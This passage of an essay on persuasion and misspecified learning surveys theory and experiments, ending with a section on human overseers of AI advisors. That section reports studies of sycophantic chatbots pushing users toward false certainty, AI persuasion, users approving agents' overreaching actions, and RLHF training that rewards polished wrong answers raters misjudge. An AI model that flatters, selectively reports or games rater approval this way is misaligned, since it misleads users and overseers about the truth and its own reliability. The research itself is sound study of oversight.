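After ten losses on red, the receiver has lost everything she earned from short selling, so she stops. She doesn't switch to buying, because buying on red would have lost her 100 in the first half, and she would need the whole second half to win that back. So she stays out of the market during 90 rises. The advisor earns 0.45 a month, compared with nothing in the benchmark.

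She ends with zero. Each colour came before as many rises as falls, so no fixed rule would have done better and her regret is also zero. But the price rose in all 90 months in which she saw red and waited, and she would have earned 90 by buying in those months. That 90 is her swap regret, which comes to 0.225 a month.

Lin and Chen's result covers receivers who always stay close to the action with the best total payoff so far for the signal they hear. Several standard no-regret algorithms work like this, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well. A sensible person who kept records might well behave this way too, which makes the example more troubling than its odd payoffs suggest.

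### Which ways of learning close the gap

Lin and Chen prove that the advisor's average payoff can exceed the benchmark by at most a constant times the receiver's average swap regret, so any excess vanishes as that regret goes to zero. This holds even if he knows her algorithm and sees how she will respond before he chooses each period's scheme.

The proof treats the signal and her action as one combined signal. Over the whole history, each combined signal goes with a rise some fraction of the time, and these fractions average out to the overall frequency of rises, as the averaging rule from the courtroom requires. The history therefore looks as if one fixed information structure had produced it. If she has little swap regret, each action she took was close to the best response to its combined signal. The advisor then can't have earned much more than the benchmark, which is what he could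 earn with a fixed scheme against a receiver who understood it. In the example, there was a rise every time she saw red and waited, so waiting was a very poor response, and all his profit came from those times.

| How the receiver learns | Least the advisor can secure in the long run | Most he can get in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on the leading record, whatever the lead | close to the benchmark | can be well above the benchmark |
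| No regret, but swap regret | close to the benchmark | can be well above the benchmark |
| No swap regret | close to the benchmark | the benchmark |

These limits don't fully protect the receiver, because the benchmark itself may be poor for her. For example, a judge with no swap regret will still convict about 60 percent of defendants and gain nothing from the prosecutor's reports. The limits can also fail if the receiver knows something relevant that the advisor doesn't, such as what an object on sale is worth to her. Lin and Chen cite earlier work on auctions and related games in which the player in the advisor's role does much better than the benchmark against a receiver with private information, even one with no swap regret.

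### Why a wrong model removes the protection

A receiver can satisfy these conditions whatever she believes, as long as she adjusts her actions to her results. The taxpayer who was wrong about the tax schedule but chose the right effort had no regret.

At a harmful steady state, by contrast, a receiver's average regret never shrinks. The overconfident worker who settled at an effort of 8 loses 2 in every period, so her regret after a thousand periods is 2,000. The buyer who overlooks the link between managers and markets pays 0.20 more for each project than it is worth. Her regret compared with never buying is therefore also 0.20 per project, and all of it goes to the advisor. The theorem allows the advisor a gain in proportion to the receiver's average swap regret, so it permits a permanent gain when that average stays constant, as it does here.

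She doesn't notice, because she uses her model, not trials, to work out what other actions would have earned. The worker believes an effort of 10 would have earned her less than an effort of 8, so she sees nothing to regret. No-regret algorithms learn what an action earns by taking it and recording the result. The bounds therefore protect only receivers who can abandon their model when following it leads to poor results. A buyer of projects who lowered her price whenever she lost money would be safe.

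### Finding out how the receiver errs

An advisor who wants to make the most of a receiver's mistake has to know how large it is. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, study a receiver who gives his reports too little weight. If Bayes' rule would move her from a prior μ to a posterior ν, she moves only part of the way, to

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mu+\alpha\,\nu,$$

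where α is between 0 and 1. The advisor knows everything except α, and he learns about it only by watching what she does.

One of their numerical cases fits their example of an online marketplace that warns merchants about possible fraud. A quarter of orders are fraudulent, a merchant runs extra checks if she thinks the chance of fraud is at least 60 percent, and her α is 0.7. A warning that is right 60 percent of the time would persuade a Bayesian, but she needs one that is right 75 percent of the time. The platform can then flag a third of all orders, and she will check every order it flags.

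It doesn't know this at first. If it assumes an α of 0.6, its warnings are right 83 percent of the time, but it can issue them for only 30 percent of orders, and it loses about 3 percentage points. If it assumes 0.8, its warnings are right only 69 percent of the time and she ignores them all, so it loses all 33 points. Pan and colleagues compare this with a shop that doesn't know what a customer will pay. If the shop sets its price too low, it earns less than it could have, and if it sets the price too high, it loses the sale.

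Their method therefore starts at the safe end, at an α of 0.467, because below that even proof of fraud couldn't persuade her. It raises α in small steps until she ignores a warning, then squares the step size and starts again from the last value that worked.

| Step | Values of α that work | Value at which she ignores the warning | Range left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 0.967 | 0.467 to 0.967 |
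| 0.25 | none | 0.717 | 0.467 to 0.717 |
| 0.0625 | 0.529, 0.592, 0.654 | 0.717 | 0.654 to 0.717 |
| 0.0039 | eleven, from 0.658 to 0.697 | 0.701 | 0.697 to 0.701 |

After four ignored warnings the platform is within a tenth of a percentage point of the best it can do. Each round involves at most one ignored warning plus a number of careful ones. The platform loses less on each careful warning as the range narrows, so its loss per round stays roughly constant. Pinning α down to one part in a million takes six rounds and one part in a trillion takes only seven, whereas halving the range each time would take 20 and 39 steps. The platform's regret, measured against an advisor who knew α from the start, grows only as log log T. Pan and colleagues prove that no method can do better in general, and they extend their method to any finite number of states and actions.

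Being predictable doesn't hurt this merchant. She knows the platform's scheme and discounts its warnings, and Pan and colleagues show that a receiver with this bias is never worse off than with no advice. She gains because she acts only on warnings that are right 75 percent of the time, when 60 percent would be enough to justify acting. A Bayesian merchant would gain nothing. The opposite bias, which their model leaves out, would hurt her. A merchant with an α of 1.5 would run checks on warnings that were right only 48 percent of the time, and would lose as a result.

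### When the receiver's error moves

The log log result assumes a fixed bias, a known prior and a receiver who considers only the current order. Pan and colleagues get the same rate without knowing the prior in problems like this one, with two states and two actions. In general, regret grows at least as fast as log T when the prior is unknown, and they leave open whether any method achieves that rate.

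If the merchant learned from experience, her earlier answers to the platform could also become out of date. She treats a warning as a 60 percent chance of fraud, but 75 percent of warned orders turn out to be fraudulent. After about 60 warnings, her record would typically favour the higher figure by 20 to 1, and she might start trusting the platform more. If her trust fell, the platform would notice at once because she would ignore its warnings. If it rose, she would follow every warning, just as before. The platform would then be stuck, like the receiver who never tests her own judgement, and would keep warning her about a third of orders when it could warn her about 42 percent.

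The receiver might also hide her error on purpose. Li and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Design Information*, study a receiver with a wrong prior. They suggest interpreting that prior as the belief on which earlier misspecified learning settled. The seller from the previous section would gain from such a mistake. Thirty percent of his products are good, but suppose a buyer is sure that 40 percent are. She will buy products labeled "high" even if he puts that label on two-thirds of the bad ones, up from three-sevenths with a correct prior. He then sells her 77 percent of his stock instead of 60 percent, and she loses 0.17 a month.

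To find out how far he can go, the advisor varies the share of bad products he labels "high" and watches whether she buys, halving the range each time. A buyer who understands this may refuse a label she would otherwise accept, so that he thinks she is more sceptical than she is and offers better labels. In Li and Lin's remedy, the advisor records her first answer, then ignores her for m periods before he uses it. If she values next period at a fraction γ of this one, a lie can gain her at most γ<sup>m+1</sup>/(1 − γ), where 1 is the most she can earn in a period. With γ at 0.9 and a delay of 50 periods, that is less than 0.05, so she will lie only when she loses almost nothing by it, and such lies barely distort his estimate. His regret grows as log² T.

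If the receiver is perfectly patient, no delay is long enough, and Li and Lin prove that no method can keep the advisor's regret from growing in proportion to time. Patience did nothing for a receiver stuck with a wrong model while she was only learning from results. It helps her once the advisor has to learn from her, but only if she understands what he is trying to find out. Li and Lin's buyer also never revises her prior, although she expects half of the products she buys to be good and only 39 percent are under the scheme that is best for the advisor.

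The advisor's task is much slower when receivers have a second source of information. In Vurankaya and Topcu's *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026), customers of an online platform also read a review site that the platform can't see. The platform observes only whether they buy, so it has to infer what they read there from how often they buy when the product is good and when it is bad. Under the paper's method, the platform's regret over T customers grows roughly as T<sup>3/4</sup>. Leaving constants aside, it falls short of the best it could do by about a tenth on average after ten thousand customers, and by about a hundredth only after a hundred million.

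## What experiments show about people who get feedback

An advisor's long-run gain depends on whether the receiver changes her behaviour when her results are poor. How people actually learn is an empirical question, so economists have given people the same problem repeatedly, with feedback, to see whether their mistakes persist.

### Two hundred rounds of one problem

Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel (2024), in *Mental Models and Learning*, used a problem from Kahneman and Tversky. Out of 100 projects, 15 are successes. A test gives the right result for 80 percent of successes and 80 percent of failures. A computer picks a project at random, and a student says how likely it is to be a success if the test is positive and if it is negative. After a positive test the answer is

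$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.8}{0.15 \times 0.8 + 0.85 \times 0.2} = 0.41,$$

and after a negative one it is 4 percent. Many people answer 80 and 20 percent instead, because they ignore how rare successes are. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

Sixty-four students in California knew both the number of successes and the accuracy of the test. They faced the problem for 200 rounds, and after each round they saw the test result and whether the project had succeeded. A list of all earlier results stayed on the screen. Another 64 students did the same without knowing either number, so they could learn only from the results.

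| Average answer after a positive test | Round 1 | Round 100 | Round 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the numbers | 64% | 53% | 54% |
| Students who didn't | 60% | 47% | 46% |
| Correct answer | 41% | 41% | 41% |

In the first round, 56 percent of the informed students answered 80 and 20, and fewer than 5 percent gave the correct answers. By the last round, 34 percent of the informed students were still within ten points of 80 and 20. Another 36 percent were within ten points of the frequencies they had seen, compared with 59 percent of the uninformed students. The students who had started at 80 and 20 accounted for this difference, since the other informed students ended up about as accurate as the uninformed ones.

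The results contained more than enough evidence to favor the correct answers, 41 and 4, over 80 and 20. Someone who compared the two pairs using the full record would typically find the correct pair 20 times as likely after about 17 rounds. Yet 13 percent of the informed students gave 80 and 20 in both the first round and the last.

Knowing less also protected the buyer in Spiegler's project example, but for a different reason. The students' extra knowledge hurt them because it gave them an answer they felt sure of.

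### What made people reconsider

In one of several variations on the experiment, Esponda and colleagues had the computer tell informed students after the first round if their answers were wrong. Nine in ten learned that both of their answers were wrong. After 200 rounds, the informed students' average answer to a positive test was 43 percent, compared with 54 percent without the message. Even those who had started at 80 and 20 percent ended at 45 percent on average, so they could learn from the results once they had a reason to.

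In another version, students could at any point lock in their answers for all the remaining rounds, though this didn't let them leave early. Half of the informed students locked in their answers within 20 rounds, and only 4 percent never did. Among the uninformed students, 94 percent kept their answers open for more than 20 rounds, and 31 percent never locked them in.

In a third version, the screen showed how often projects with a positive test had succeeded so far, so students did not have to count. The average answer fell to 44 percent for informed students and 41 percent for uninformed ones, although 8 percent of the informed students still answered 80 and 20 in both the first and last rounds.

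To separate confidence from inattention, Esponda and colleagues fitted a simple model of learning. A student starts with a belief p<sub>0</sub>, which counts for as much as η observations. She then sees n results in which a share f are successes, but takes in only a fraction σ of them. Her new belief is

$$\frac{\eta\,p_0 + \sigma n f}{\eta + \sigma n}.$$

For positive tests, the estimates of η were 4.2 for informed students and 2.2 for uninformed ones, and the estimates of σ were 0.10 and 0.18. A student sees about 59 positive tests in 200 rounds. If she starts at 64 percent with the informed students' confidence and attention, she would end at about 51 percent under the formula. She would reach 48 percent with the uninformed students' attention and 43 percent with full attention.

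This student would accept the truth after a few dozen results if she took them in, unlike a receiver with a misspecified model. But she ignores nine in ten, like the inattentive people whom Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein study. Esponda and colleagues cite a field example, seaweed farmers in Indonesia who kept using pods of the wrong size. The farmers had plenty of evidence about pod size but never examined it in a way that would have shown them that size mattered.

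The experiment doesn't show whether the informed students had stopped learning or were learning slowly. If the formula held for 1,000 rounds, their average would reach about 44 percent, but their actual average was no lower in round 200 than in round 100. The difference may not matter much for an advisor, because at one decision a month, 200 rounds would take almost 17 years.

The students also learned the answer better than the reason for it. Near the end, the experimenters summarised the results for all the students until almost all of them answered the original problem correctly. Then they changed the numbers, so that 95 of the 100 projects were successes and the test was right 85 percent of the time. Although all the students knew the new numbers, 25 percent of those who had known the original numbers from the start ignored the base rate, as did 47 percent of the others. The correct chance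 of success after a negative test was 77 percent, but those who had known the original numbers said 41 percent on average. An advisor who could change the problem from time to time would therefore find that much of the old mistake remained.

### When a clear explanation protects a mistake

Esponda and colleagues found a similar pattern in a voting problem. They gave each of four versions to 130 people online. A participant votes for either a safe option that pays $6 or a risky one that pays $10 or nothing. A computer also votes, and the risky option is chosen only if both vote for it. The computer votes for it only when it will pay $10, so a participant who votes for it always earns $6 or $10. Voting for the risky option is therefore never worse than voting for the safe one, but most people see a choice between safety and risk.

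Participants voted for 99 rounds, and between rounds they saw what other people had earned from each option. By the last round, 57 percent of those who knew the payoffs and the computer's rule voted for the risky option, compared with 75 percent of those who had started without this information. The informed participants were more confident in their first vote, at 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.6 for the others.

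The experimenters then described the same options in a deliberately complicated way. Informed participants were less confident, at 3.4, and 70 percent of them voted correctly in the last round. Confused people check the results, so an advisor who wanted a mistake to last would do better to explain the problem simply and make the wrong answer look obvious.

### Overconfident people who experiment

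Base-rate neglect is an error about how to use evidence. Heidhues and colleagues predict that people who overrate their own ability will draw the wrong conclusion about something else, as the overconfident worker did about the return to her effort. Other experiments test this prediction.

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2020) tested this in a laboratory. Overconfident participants repeatedly chose poor actions, misread the output and formed false beliefs about the quantity they were trying to learn. Giving them more chances to experiment didn't help, and sometimes made things worse. A later version of the paper, *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, suggests that the theory can explain why extra feedback doesn't always lead people to correct their actions.

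Another experiment only partly supports the theory. Participants took tests that were sometimes marked wrongly and judged how accurate the marker was. Overconfident participants thought the marker was less accurate, as the theory predicts, but the experimenters found no sign that this came from how they learned. Enough data can correct distrust that a person starts with, but more data may not help someone whose own results keep adding to it, which is the problem Heidhues and colleagues describe.

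Drobner and Orhun (2023) registered a design for a much larger test, with 2,000 participants in the United States. It isolates how people's beliefs about their ability affect what they infer about an outside factor, and how that inference affects their effort. The test lasts only two periods, so it can show whether people make the first wrong inference but not whether the error persists through years of results. In research on investors, Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) report that biased learning led participants in their experiment to take more risk.

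### An advisor who saves his lie

None of these participants faced anyone who gained from their mistakes. Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) added such a person in *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, using a game much like the art dealer's. Their historical example is the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network that the Germans took over during the Second World War. The Germans kept radioing accurate and important information to Moscow, probably so that Moscow would believe a false report at a key moment.

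The experiment took place in Paris with 417 people, mostly undergraduates. An advisor and a receiver stayed together for 20 periods. Each period, the advisor learned whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message claiming to say which. The receiver then chose any number from 0 to 1, earned more the closer it was to the hidden number, and found out whether the message was true. The fifth period counted five times as much as any other. In the main version, a fifth of the advisors were machines that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more the further the receiver was from the truth, and the rules made each of them lie 9 to 11 times in the 20 periods. Receivers knew that human advisors lied half the time on average, but not what the advisors earned.

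If everyone reasoned perfectly, about 14 percent of human advisors would tell the truth four times and then lie in the fifth period. The actual share was 28 percent, and these advisors earned an average of 361 points over the first five periods, compared with 292 for advisors who lied earlier.

Suppose a receiver who has seen four true messages assumes that human advisors lie half the time in every period. She puts the chance that she faces a machine at

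$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times (1/2)^4} = 0.8,$$

so she expects a lie in the fifth period with a probability of only 10 percent. But 22 percent of all pairs had a human advisor who was saving his lie for that period, and 20 percent had a machine. A message from an advisor with a clean record was therefore about as likely to be false as true.

Among receivers who had seen no lie before the fifth period, 57 percent trusted the advisor at least as much in that period as before. Only 24 percent had grown more trusting over the earlier periods and then became cautious in the fifth. The trusting receivers could expect to earn 615 points over the five periods, and the cautious ones 695. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose one half would have earned 675, so the trusting receivers would have done better without an advisor.

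When Ettinger and Jehiel doubled the weight of the fifth period or halved the share of machines, about as many advisors used the tactic as before. With perfect reasoning, the share of advisors using it would have risen to 18 percent in the first case and fallen to 7.5 percent in the second. Their theory assumes that three-quarters of people know only average behaviour, and it predicts that 27 percent of advisors use the tactic in every version. They chose the three-quarters figure to fit the main results, so the best evidence for the theory is that the share of advisors using the tactic stayed about the same in the other versions.

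The experiment made the mistake easy by giving receivers exactly the coarse average that, according to the theory, people rely on. It therefore shows how people use such an average, but not whether they would arrive at one by themselves. There were also signs of learning when receivers knew what human advisors earned. Behaviour was much the same in the first two plays of the game but began to change in later plays.

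### Evidence picked from a larger pile

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) studies an advisor who can't lie but can choose what to show. In the experiment, 414 students at Columbia and New York University each played 30 rounds, with a new partner every round. The computer chooses a red or a yellow urn with equal probability. Each ball is marked with a letter from A to D, and 45 percent of the balls in the red urn are marked A, compared with 10 percent in the yellow urn. The advisor knows the urn's colour, sees several balls drawn from it and can show the receiver at most one or at most three of them, depending on the version of the game. The receiver then says how likely the urn is to be red. The advisor earns more the higher this answer is, and the receiver earns more on average the more accurate it is.

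If the advisor has drawn a single ball and shows an A, the probability that the urn is red is 82 percent, and receivers gave that answer on average. If he has drawn 50 balls, he will almost certainly have an A whichever urn they come from. If every advisor showed his best ball, an A would then give no information about the urn and the right answer would be 50 percent, but receivers said 64 percent.

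Receivers allowed for selection, but not enough. The table compares advisors who could choose which balls to show with advisors who had no more balls than they could show. It gives how many points receivers took off equally good evidence when the advisor had a choice, and how many they should have taken off given how advisors actually behaved.

| Balls shown | Balls drawn | Receivers' markdown | Correct markdown |
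|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 29 |
| 1 | 50 | 17 | 26 |
| 3 | 10 | 25 | 31 |
| 3 | 50 | 28 | 43 |

These figures come from the last 15 rounds, after 15 rounds in which receivers got unusually complete feedback and saw both the colour of the urn and every ball the advisor could have shown. In many versions they grew more sceptical over the session, but on average their answers were still 5 to 12 points too high when the advisor could choose which balls to show. Farina and colleagues can reproduce the pattern by assuming that some receivers fully allow for this selection and the others take the evidence at face value. This fits Enke's finding that few people fall between those extremes.

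Not every advisor took advantage. In the two versions in the table with three balls shown, 9 and 17 percent of advisors showed their best balls when the urn was red but often showed poor ones when it was yellow. These advisors earned almost half less than the most selective advisors with 10 balls, and about a fifth less with 50. Their honesty makes the other advisors more believable. If a sixth of advisors never showed an A from a yellow urn, the probability that the urn was red after a single A out of 50 balls would be about 55 percent instead of 50.

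Receivers made little use of this extra information. When the advisor showed three balls out of 50, a receiver who understood how advisors behaved could have given answers that had a correlation of 0.39 with the colour. Receivers' actual answers had a correlation of 0.15, which is also below the 0.22 that the theory, in which every advisor is selective, predicts.

The same thing happens outside the laboratory. Farina and colleagues cite research by Koehler and Mercer, who found that mutual fund companies advertise the funds that have performed better. Unlike the students, who saw the other balls, an investor who reads these advertisements doesn't see the other funds.

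### Predictions that still need a test

The experiments partly support the view that an advisor can exploit a wrong model indefinitely. Some people keep a wrong answer through 100 or 200 rounds of clear feedback, and an advisor who knows how receivers use averages can profit from that. But nobody tried to prolong the students' base-rate neglect, so that experiment doesn't show how much longer an advisor could have made it last. It also didn't include anyone in the position of Spiegler's central bank, whose gain depends on the public deriving forecasts from a wrong causal graph.

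Jehiel and Samuelson predict endless manipulation only if an advisor can rebuild his reputation after lying. Advisors in the Paris game couldn't, because the machines never lied, so a single lie proved that the advisor was human. After a lie, receivers' choices were on average almost exactly halfway between believing the next message and disbelieving it. A test of the prediction would need honest advisors who sometimes make mistakes, and enough periods for a dishonest advisor to rebuild his reputation.

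Bird and Frug's advisor, who relies on controlling the evidence, faces the same receiver permanently and never shows her what he held back, whereas the students met a new advisor every round and then saw all of his balls. The experiment is still relevant because bad advisors who refused to show misleading evidence would reveal to Bird and Frug's receiver that they were bad, though this would make her trust the remaining bad advisors more.

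The most useful result for the view that doubt restrains the advisor is that students reconsidered their answers when a message told them they were wrong. But the experimenters who sent it gained nothing from the students' mistakes, and an advisor who did gain from them would not send it. Esponda and colleagues saw some students change their answers gradually and others change them suddenly after a lot of evidence, as people testing a hypothesis would. They didn't design the experiment to distinguish these kinds of learning.

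Ko predicts that an advisor will become more honest when receivers are quick to doubt him. This prediction applies when the advisor can commit to a scheme and receivers can stop trusting it. None of these experiments meets both conditions, and none measures how strong the evidence must be before people abandon a model.

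## Human overseers and AI advisors

Many people now do a job much like the receiver's. A developer approves or rejects the steps an AI agent proposes as it changes her company's software. An analyst asks a chatbot to summarise forty reports and forwards the summary if it looks right. Both depend on a system that has handled more material than they have seen. According to the theory, such an overseer can stay wrong for years, but only under conditions that vary from one job to the next.

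### When approving hides the result

Ko's drivers slowed down at the warning sign and so never learned whether the police were there. Approval can likewise leave an overseer unaware of a mistake. The developer knows within a minute if she approves a change that crashes the program, but when the analyst forwards a summary that omits the one report contradicting the others, nothing happens, and she counts it as another good summary. Rejecting teaches an overseer even less, because she never sees what the rejected step would have done.

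Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much an assistant's past accuracy affects people's trust in it. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which argued for whatever answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. Students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth, the assistant argued against the student's own answer in every group, on a question the student was unsure about.

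| Assistant's record in the first four conversations | Students it persuaded in the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

About 40 percent of students would have switched by chance. A student who began by thinking every level of accuracy equally likely would, after four wrong answers out of four, give the next answer a one-in-six chance of being right. She should almost never have switched, but most students did.

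Still, the assistant's record made a difference, but not when the researchers withheld the correct answers. Across four experiments, Jones and colleagues report that with feedback, a helpful assistant persuaded people 67 percent of the time and an unhelpful one 21 percent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 percent for the helpful assistant and 48 percent for the unhelpful one. The researchers expect prompt feedback to be rare in practice, because people mostly ask about things they don't know, the results of financial or career advice come late, and a failed job application has many possible causes.

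People overseeing agents that work on files face a slightly different problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 user reports and finds that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned off approval prompts to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the user couldn't judge the command because the prompt didn't show its effect on their files. For example, a short command that starts a script looks routine whatever the script contains.

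### Evidence that the system picks

Bird and Frug's advisor saw two grades a month and had to show one of them. An AI system that reports on its own work often has more freedom in what it shows. The analyst's chatbot chooses which six of the forty reports to quote, and a coding agent may run twelve checks and mention nine.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies nearly the same arrangement, with the same numbers. A user wonders whether a claim is true, such as that a vaccine is safe. In each round she voices an opinion, choosing each side with probability equal to her belief in it. The chatbot draws two facts, each of which points to the truth with probability 0.6, and tells her one. An impartial chatbot picks at random, while a sycophantic one picks the fact that supports what she has just said, whether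 or not she is right.

Suppose the claim is true, the chatbot is always sycophantic but never invents anything, and she thinks it picks at random. As with Bird and Frug's grades, it has a fact to support her 84 percent of the time when she voices the true opinion and 64 percent of the time when she voices the false one. If she gives the truth a probability b, the share of facts she hears in favour of the truth is

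$$0.84\,b + 0.36\,(1-b) = 0.36 + 0.48\,b,$$

which falls below one half once b is under 0.29. If she starts from even odds, hearing three more facts against the claim than for it takes her below that point, and from there the chatbot's agreement tends to carry her further. Following all the possible paths, about 15 percent of such users end up permanently certain of the falsehood. With an impartial chatbot, none would. The chatbot has no aim of convincing her of either side.

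Chandra and colleagues tested the obvious remedies, which are to make the chatbot truthful and to warn the user. They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each setting and counted the users who at some point became 99 percent sure of the falsehood. The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and infers from the replies how often the chatbot is being sycophantic.

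| Chatbot | User | Share of sycophantic replies at which false certainty is clearly more common than with an impartial chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| May invent facts | Unsuspecting | 10% and above |
| Only true facts | Unsuspecting | 10% and above |
| May invent facts | Warned | 10% to 50% |
| Only true facts | Warned | 20% and above |

Both remedies made false certainty rarer but did not eliminate it. A warned user could detect a chatbot that invented facts most of the time. A chatbot that selected true facts was harder to detect, probably because, as Chandra and colleagues suggest, selected facts leave fainter statistical traces than invented ones.

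Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, study a user who supplies the wrong idea herself. She tells the chatbot her hypothesis, and it replies with an example that would be typical if her hypothesis were true. She treats the example as a random sample from the world. Averaged across many users, beliefs don't change, because the examples appear as often as the users would have predicted. But each user becomes more confident in the hypothesis she named first.

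An experiment tested this on 557 people with a puzzle from 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which in this version was that all three are even. Someone who guesses "going up by two" can't tell from 8, 10, 12 that she is wrong, because the sequence fits both rules. In each of three rounds, participants saw a new sequence from GPT-5.1 and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

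| Sequences the AI showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| GPT-5.1 without special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot raised confidence only a little. The large gap comes from the random sequences, which showed most people that their guess was wrong or at least doubtful. The session took about five minutes, so the experiment shows how a mistake persists over a few rounds but gives little evidence about what happens over years.

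Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) provide the strongest evidence on the other side in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave about 1,500 Americans ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as dividing money between savings and shares or estimating a tax bill. Participants said which way they leaned, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A version told to be more sycophantic brought people together less but didn't push them apart. Of 249 researchers asked beforehand, 82 percent expected the ordinary chatbot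 to push people apart.

A slanted selection can therefore still be useful. More than a third of what the chatbot raised went against the user, and some of that was new to her. In the models of Bird and Frug and of Chandra and colleagues, the receiver gets only one weak fact at a time, which gives the advisor much more room to mislead. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made each decision only once, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to someone who returns to the same question every week.

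### Which explanation she reaches for

When an AI advisor gets something wrong, its overseer may think that it slipped, that the question was hard, that she asked badly, or that it tends to give her what she seems to want. Only the last explanation gives her a reason to read its *good* reports differently. In Ko's terms, it is the rival model that would let her evidence count against the advisor.

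The students who talked to the assistant that was always wrong noticed its errors. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the frequency of incorrect statements at 5.6. They rated honest error (5.7) and an instruction to mislead (5.9) almost equally as explanations. The researchers had instructed it to mislead. Jones and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice. An overseer who suspects ignorance will check the difficult answers and miss an advisor that slants the easy-looking ones.

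People also have to guess what an AI's error on one question implies about its answers to others. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) collected such guesses and the reasons for them. One participant was confident because "This question is just math, it should know", and another lost confidence because the system had stumbled on an easy question. Such rules work better for human colleagues, whose skills tend to go together, than for language models, whose performance Jones and colleagues call inconsistent and unpredictable. An overseer who pools easy and hard questions makes the art collector's mistake, and she can make it even when no one is trying to exploit her.

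### Fourteen minutes and twenty years

The investor in the first example kept her adviser for twenty years, but the best-known measurements of AI persuasion cover a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 6,923 people discuss political questions, or a donation to charity, with AI systems or human persuaders. The political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI systems moved attitudes 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite competitive debaters.

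These questions had no correct answer for experience to confirm, and the persuaders were strangers to the people they persuaded. The study measured the effect of a single conversation, and the AI moved people further than humans did. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. They also found, which matters for oversight, that the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people felt that their partner had made things up.

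The longest recorded relationships are those of people who became deluded while talking to chatbots for weeks. Chandra and colleagues cite a support organisation that has documented almost 300 such cases, and note that two of the best-known users suspected flattery but continued anyway. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines real conversations of this kind. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 percent of their messages, and sometimes dismissed evidence against the user's ideas. These logs show that a long relationship can sustain a false belief, but they come from people for whom things went wrong, so they can't show how often this happens.

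At work, a long relationship seems to affect attention more than belief. The students in Esponda and colleagues' study took in only about a tenth of the results on their screens, and people who approve an agent's actions also look less carefully over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners who clicked through familiar prompts and skipped reviews under time pressure. A long run of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue, which a company could mistake for trust. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had to approve an agent's actions let through 96 of the 238 that went beyond its task (40 percent). Another group wrote rules in advance and saw only the actions that their rules referred back to them. They let through 67 percent of the overreaching actions they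 saw. The two groups saw different mixes of actions, so the rules may not explain the difference.

Experience can also help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic suggesting that experienced users more often let agents proceed without asking, but also interrupt them more often. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who used AI weekly moved further from their initial leanings than occasional users did.

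AI advisors are also replaced faster than human ones. GPT-4.5, for example, is already out of service. If users carry their trust over from one version to the next, they are treating several advisors as one and judging the new version by its predecessors' record.

### The same steady state without a plan

A system that planned to mislead its overseer would choose its reports for their effect on her beliefs, as the art dealer did when he was honest about four minor pieces. Its behaviour would change when the stakes or her checks changed. Training can produce similar reports even if the system has no plan to mislead. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rate a model's answers, and developers adjust the model so that it gives more of the kinds of answer they rate highly. This rewards answers the raters believe are good, including those they misjudge.

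Suppose a model can give plain or polished answers. Plain answers are correct 60 percent of the time, and raters approve 90 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the wrong ones. Polished answers are correct only 50 percent of the time, but raters approve 60 percent of the wrong ones because of the polish.

| Style | Correct | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 66% |
| Polished | 50% | 75% |

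Training a model on human approval favours polished answers. The raters see their approval rate rise by nine points and conclude that the model has improved. If they never learn which answers were right, they see no evidence against that conclusion, and the model's answers are the best response to their ratings. This is close to a self-confirming equilibrium, although nobody intends to deceive anyone.

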